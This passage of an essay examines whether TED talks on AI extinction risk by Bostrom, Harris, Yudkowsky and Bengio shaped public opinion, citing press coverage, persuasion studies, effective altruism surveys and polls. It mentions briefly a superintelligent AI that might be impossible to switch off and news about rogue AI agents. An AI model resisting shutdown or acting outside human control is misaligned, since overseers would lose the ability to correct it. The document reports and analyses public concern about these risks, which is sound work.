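Raffi Khatchadourian's long New Yorker profile of Bostrom, *The Doomsday Invention* (2015), took Bostrom's book, not his TED talk, as its starting point. Khatchadourian presented Bostrom as a serious and rather eccentric thinker who blended his own vegetable drinks and had arranged for a company to freeze his body. He reported that many prominent AI researchers found Bostrom's views implausible, partly because AI could "barely guide robots to open doors". One researcher said he didn't worry about the danger for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars.

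Khatchadourian also gave an example of an expert badly misjudging progress. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio of MIT predicted that at least twenty years of basic research would be needed before a machine could describe what was in a picture, but a month later Google announced a system that wrote captions for pictures.

At the end of the profile, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, tells Bostrom that he expects AI "no sooner than 2070". He already doubted that people could keep control of it, and told Khatchadourian in 2015 that less intelligent things do not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. Rapid progress later gave him reason to expect AI sooner. By May 2023 he had left Google and was warning, as Fortune (2023) reported, that things able to outsmart people threatened humanity's survival.

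IBTimes UK's *AI expert Nick Bostrom* covered Bostrom's talk less carefully. It said he believed that the first AI to surpass humans would be impossible to switch off, when he had said only that people should not be confident they could do so. The article also said an intelligence explosion was expected in 30 to 40 years, although Bostrom had told the audience that nobody really knew how long it would take.

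By 2023 reporters were covering the warnings as one side of a public argument. Axios' *Postcard from an AI-centric TED* (2023) noted that technology had not dominated the conference this much for some time. MediaPost described Greg Brockman of OpenAI showing off ChatGPT, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calling for an international body to regulate AI, and Yudkowsky then adding to the fear. An attendee's essay, House of Beautiful Business' *We Are All Going to Die, Thanks to AI*, was more critical of the people building AI than of Yudkowsky. The writer thought he seemed to be grieving already, and that none of the AI creators on stage seemed particularly trustworthy. Axios observed that the talks had paid less attention to jobs and to harm to marginalised people. Warnings about extinction are more likely to displace these topics at a conference than in public concern, because stage time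 is limited and public worry may not be, but the optimists' demonstrations also took up time.

The balance shifted toward optimism the following year. Axios' *AI optimists crowd out doubters at TED* (2024) reported that industry leaders mentioned risk only briefly. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft called AI a new digital species. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted companies to cooperate on safe designs as they approached human-level AI, but did not explain how they would do so. Helen Toner, who had left OpenAI's board, called for outside audits.

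In 2025, the year of Bengio's talk, WBUR's *Speakers at TED 2025 celebrated AI's potential and warned of its dangers* (2025) gave equal weight to hope and alarm. Axios' *AI is already everywhere* (2025) found the subject turning up even in talks about nature, family and the arts. It led with the criticism that AI systems remained dangerously unreliable. That criticism concerns products already in use rather than the superintelligence Bostrom discussed.

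## Did the talks change minds or make the subject mainstream?

The best argument that the talks had influence is their timing. Bostrom and Harris explained the control problem to a general audience in 2015 and 2016, when few people outside the field had heard of it, and the TED name made a strange idea look respectable. The two talks drew more than ten million views. When ChatGPT came out, some of those viewers would already have understood why anyone might fear a machine smarter than its makers, and a few might have been working on the problem. If so, the talks changed viewers' minds, recruited people to the field and helped prepare the public conversation that followed. A talk could also have one of these effects without the others. For example, if it persuaded only a thousand graduate students, it could transform AI safety research without changing the results of opinion polls.

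Named people who credit one of the talks with their own concern are hard to find. Jordan Bates, who wrote a blog post about Harris's talk, comes close. Bates was baffled when intelligent people first started discussing superintelligence, which sounded like science fiction, but later came to share their concern. Bates attributes this to further reading, not to Harris. Bengio dated his own change of mind to trying out ChatGPT. Big Think's *Nick Bostrom*, an author biography, says Bostrom's 2014 book "helped spark a global conversation about the future of AI", but lists TED only as a credential. Author biographies tend to flatter, so this would have been a natural place to credit the talk too.

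### Changing viewers' minds

Nobody appears to have run an experiment with any of the four talks. The closest substitute is a pre-post survey, which asks the same people the same questions before and after they see something. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports one from a Harvard event in March 2026. Nate Soares, who is the president of MIRI and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, spoke for about 13 minutes, slightly less than Harris did at TED. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put questions and counterarguments to him for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

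About 180 people attended, and 89 of them gave answers to both surveys that the researchers could match. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power if AI companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change because people had to choose one of seven ranges, so the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of another. 54 people chose the same range both times, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

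Kestin and Soares found the largest rises among people who had heard little about the subject:

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The newcomers are the most relevant group for TED, since many of the people who watched Bostrom in 2015 must have been new to the subject. But there were only fifteen of them, and they had chosen to spend an evening on a book with "everyone dies" in its title. The drop among experts comes from only two people. The audience as a whole was already far more worried than AI researchers, who gave a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5% when a 2023 survey asked them a similar question.

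The study also had no control group, such as an audience at a lecture on another subject. Some of the rise could therefore come from people giving the answer they thought the speaker wanted, although they answered anonymously. Forty people filled in only the first survey, and if some of them left early because Soares had not impressed them, the matched group would look more persuadable than the full audience. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the study, so a replication by someone with no stake in the result would be valuable. Even without these problems, the study could not separate the effect of his 13-minute talk from that of the 48-minute discussion, which most people who watch a TED talk at home don't get.

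The newcomers' confidence in their estimates also rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, more than any other group's. Kestin and Soares interpret the general rise in confidence as greater clarity. It could also mean that people felt surer than they should have after hearing one side's best advocate for an hour.

Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to raise awareness of these risks, published a larger study with a less committed audience in 2023. She showed 500 Americans and Dutch people one of ten news articles or videos about AI and extinction, with fifty people seeing each item. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos had a larger effect than articles, which is mildly encouraging for TED, but her summary names no TED talk among the materials. Readers of the summary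 picked out a CNN segment featuring Stephen Hawking as especially effective.

Georgiadis also asked people to rank the events most likely to cause extinction, and counted someone's awareness as raised if AI appeared on their list or moved up it afterwards. By that measure, the materials raised awareness in 40% of people on average. This test is generous, because someone who has just read about AI and extinction will easily think of AI when asked about extinction a few minutes later. It also ignores people who moved AI down the list, so even random changes in a group's answers would have looked like increased awareness.

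In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory repeated the exercise with 350 Americans and seven new items, including an article Yudkowsky wrote for *Time*. His article raised readers' mean estimate of the risk by 11 points, the most of any item. This is probably the closest thing to a test of the TED talk he gave that month. Another *Time* article, by Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy, raised the estimate by about 4 points, so the outlet alone does not explain his result. The result is some reassurance for the LessWrong members who worried that Yudkowsky put people off, although the participants read his words and did not see him deliver them.

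Awareness rose more after items from outlets that participants trusted, such as *The Economist*, than after items from Fox News. TED talks may also raise awareness more if viewers trust TED. But with fifty people per item, small differences between items mean little, and the researchers measured only what people thought immediately afterwards. Participants were also paid and had agreed to read or watch something, whereas TED viewers can stop watching if they get bored.

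Persuading people that a risk is real may not lead them to do anything about it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 short messages about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find out what would move people to sign a petition or contact their representative. There were three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each participant saw fifteen sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. Existential risk did better among people aged 18 to 24 than in any other age group, but it still came fourth of the six themes.

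This method only ranks messages against each other, so even the lowest-ranked message could have persuaded many people. A single sentence is also too short to explain how a machine with a badly chosen goal could do harm, while Bostrom had a whole talk to explain it. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people avoid thinking about their own deaths and find it hard to care about a danger they have never experienced. Harris had made a similar complaint in his TED talk.

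A poll suggests that many people believe AI could end humanity but don't treat it as a priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported that 27% of 3,008 registered American voters thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6% of all the voters named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of the voters thought extinction likely and did not name AI as a top issue. The talks could similarly have persuaded many viewers of the risk without making it a priority for them.

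### Recruiting people to the field

The best data on how people join a movement related to AI risk come from surveys of effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. Many of them consider AI one of the most serious risks in the world. Moss's *EA Survey 2019* reported that 4.6% of 2,137 respondents, or about 98 people, had first heard of effective altruism from a TED talk, so TED talks can bring people into the movement.

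It was usually the same talk, however. Of the 76 people who gave details, 78% mentioned Peter Singer, the philosopher best known for arguing that people in rich countries should give far more to the poor. William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, came next with 5%. Moss lists several other speakers with one mention each, and neither Bostrom nor Harris is among them.

Harris did bring people into effective altruism, but through his podcast. In the same survey, 59% of the 115 people who gave details about a podcast mentioned his. That is about 68 people, slightly more than mentioned Singer's talk. (MacAskill, who had been a guest, came up in 63% of the comments, so many people must have named both.) Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* found that podcasts had introduced 15.2% of that year's newcomers to the movement and attributed 59% of these cases to Harris, which works out to about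 9% of all newcomers. On the podcast, Harris could talk to MacAskill about effective altruism for an hour or more, while his TED talk lasted under fifteen minutes and was about a different subject.

These surveys measure how people came to effective altruism, not AI safety. A student who learned of the control problem from Bostrom's talk and later heard about effective altruism from a friend would have ticked "personal contact". An engineer who watched Harris's talk and went straight into safety research might never have filled in the survey. So the absence of the AI talks from the answers is only weak evidence that they recruited nobody. It would be more useful to ask people who work on AI safety where they first heard of the risk and let them name a particular talk.

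The 2020 survey contains one hint that counting recruits may understate TED's influence. Rethink Priorities found that highly engaged members were more likely than others to have first heard of the movement from a TED talk, and less likely to have first heard of it from a podcast. Rethink Priorities warns that this may have nothing to do with the format, because recent recruits tend to be less involved and many of them had come through podcasts.

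### Moving the public conversation

Unprompted awareness is the share of people who name AI as an extinction risk when the question does not mention AI. The Existential Risk Observatory measures it by asking Americans to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction in the next hundred years. Answers of "robots" or "computers" count as AI, but "technology" does not. The newest figure, from the Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, is ten points higher than in December 2025. The table shows each survey's result and some of the events that came before it.

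| Survey | Named AI | Events since the previous survey |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | Bostrom's book and talk, Harris's talk, release of ChatGPT |
| April 2023 | 12% | ChatGPT's spread, letter calling for a pause |
| April 2024 | 15% | Statement on extinction, Yudkowsky's talk |
| December 2025 | 24% | Bengio's talk, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |
| 2026 | 34% | Faster AI progress, news about rogue AI agents |

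The 7% figure is the hardest to reconcile with the view that the talks made the subject mainstream. Only about one American in fourteen named AI in December 2022, although Bostrom's talk had been online for more than seven years and Harris's for six, and Harris's had already received most of its views.

The measure is strict. Readers of the Existential Risk Observatory's survey objected that someone could know all about the argument and still put nuclear war, a pandemic and climate change on the list. The survey's author accepted the point but doubted that it changed the results much, and cautioned that some participants did not take the questions seriously. With samples of about 300, each figure could be off by four or five points by chance, so the rise from 12% to 15% may not be real. The overall rise from 7% to 34% is far too large to be due to chance.

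Simple arithmetic limits how much of this the talks could have caused directly. TED's site had counted 6.2 million views for Harris and 4.6 million for Bostrom. Suppose that every one of those views came from a different American adult, of whom there are roughly 267 million:

10.8 million ÷ 267 million ≈ 4%.

Adding the 3.7 million views that YouTube listed for Harris, in case TED had not already included them, would raise this to about 5.4%. The true ceiling is somewhat higher because Bostrom's count is old, but the real American audience was surely much smaller because TED has viewers all over the world and some people watched both talks. If half the 10.8 million views came from different American adults, and the talks raised awareness in 40% of them, as Georgiadis's materials did, the talks would have made about 0.8% of American adults newly aware, assuming nobody forgot.

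The later talks can't have contributed much more in this way. Yudkowsky's talk came out in the year when awareness barely changed. Even if everyone who had watched Bengio's talk on YouTube by June 2025 were American, they would make up fewer than one in a thousand American adults.

The arithmetic leaves out the people viewers talked to. A journalist who watched Bostrom's talk and then wrote about AI could have reached more people than the talk did. But other causes also contributed, and most of them had a larger effect.

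Elon Musk recommended Bostrom's book in August 2014, months before the TED talk, and Bill Gates recommended it the following year. Some of the most famous people in technology were therefore already reading Bostrom when TED put him on stage. Similarly, the organisers invited Yudkowsky at a few days' notice in 2023, when AI was all over the news. Existing interest in AI helps to explain why these talks were given, so a talk can coincide with a burst of public interest without having caused it.

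Awareness of AI existential risk rose from 7% to 12% in the months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and the Existential Risk Observatory attributed the rise to the surge of media coverage. In each of its April 2023 surveys, at least 80% of participants had heard of ChatGPT, a level of recognition that none of the TED talks came near.

The open letters of 2023 put the word "extinction" in headlines, but Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the letters and the international AI safety summit that Britain hosted that November. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when the press covered suicides that followed conversations with chatbots. A six-minute talk by Yudkowsky probably didn't lead the public to search for the subject either, since a warning signed by the people building the technology had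 not.

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, a leading AI company, and posted a public warning that AI could end humanity. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that his post had over 115 million views and that he had left two months before he would have received any of his equity. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) noted that others had already raised similar concerns. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* said the resignation had brought AI risk to public attention.

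A post on X can register a view when it merely passes across a screen, so comparing posts is safer than relying on a single count. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Jan Leike's very similar post about resigning from OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, almost the same as Harris's total on TED's site. Mrinank Sharma's post about leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million in two days. The magazine concluded that Coxon's argument was not obviously new, but that the public was much more ready to hear it.

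The talks may have helped prepare the public to worry about AI, but the timing of the change in opinion makes them unlikely to be the main explanation. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42% to 61% among American liberals between 2023 and 2026, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%. To explain this, talks from 2015 and 2016 would have to have taken effect several years later, and only among liberals. A writer for the Existential Risk Observatory suspects that the change came from faster AI progress and a summer of news about rogue AI agents.

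The subject was mainstream by the end of that September. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% of Americans very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. That is more than twice the 34% who named AI unprompted, because agreeing with a worry is easier than coming up with one. Asked which concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. The public has therefore become worried about AI and survival, but has not quite adopted the worry that Bostrom and Harris described, in which nobody needs to intend harm.

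### A few powerful viewers

All of these measures would miss a talk's influence on a handful of important people. For example, an investor could have heard Bostrom's talk in the hall in 2015 and later paid for a safety research institute, or a government adviser could have watched it online and remembered it when drafting a policy. TED's counter would include one view from the adviser and none from the investor. A poll of 300 Americans would almost certainly include neither of them, and the effective altruism surveys would miss them unless they had joined the movement.

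This kind of influence is quite plausible. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research suggesting that elites and institutions largely determine policy on issues the public isn't paying attention to, and before ChatGPT hardly anyone was paying attention to the risk of human extinction from AI. TED's conferences also attract many rich and well-connected people, so the audience in the hall may have mattered more than the millions who watched online.

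To test the influence of Bostrom's talk, researchers would have to ask funders, officials and company founders where they first came across the argument, and check their answers against emails or speeches from the time. Even then, it would be difficult to separate the talk's effect from that of everything else Bostrom was doing. He has given more than 1,000 interviews, according to Big Think. An investor who had seen the talk, read the book and heard Musk praise it might not know which had persuaded them.
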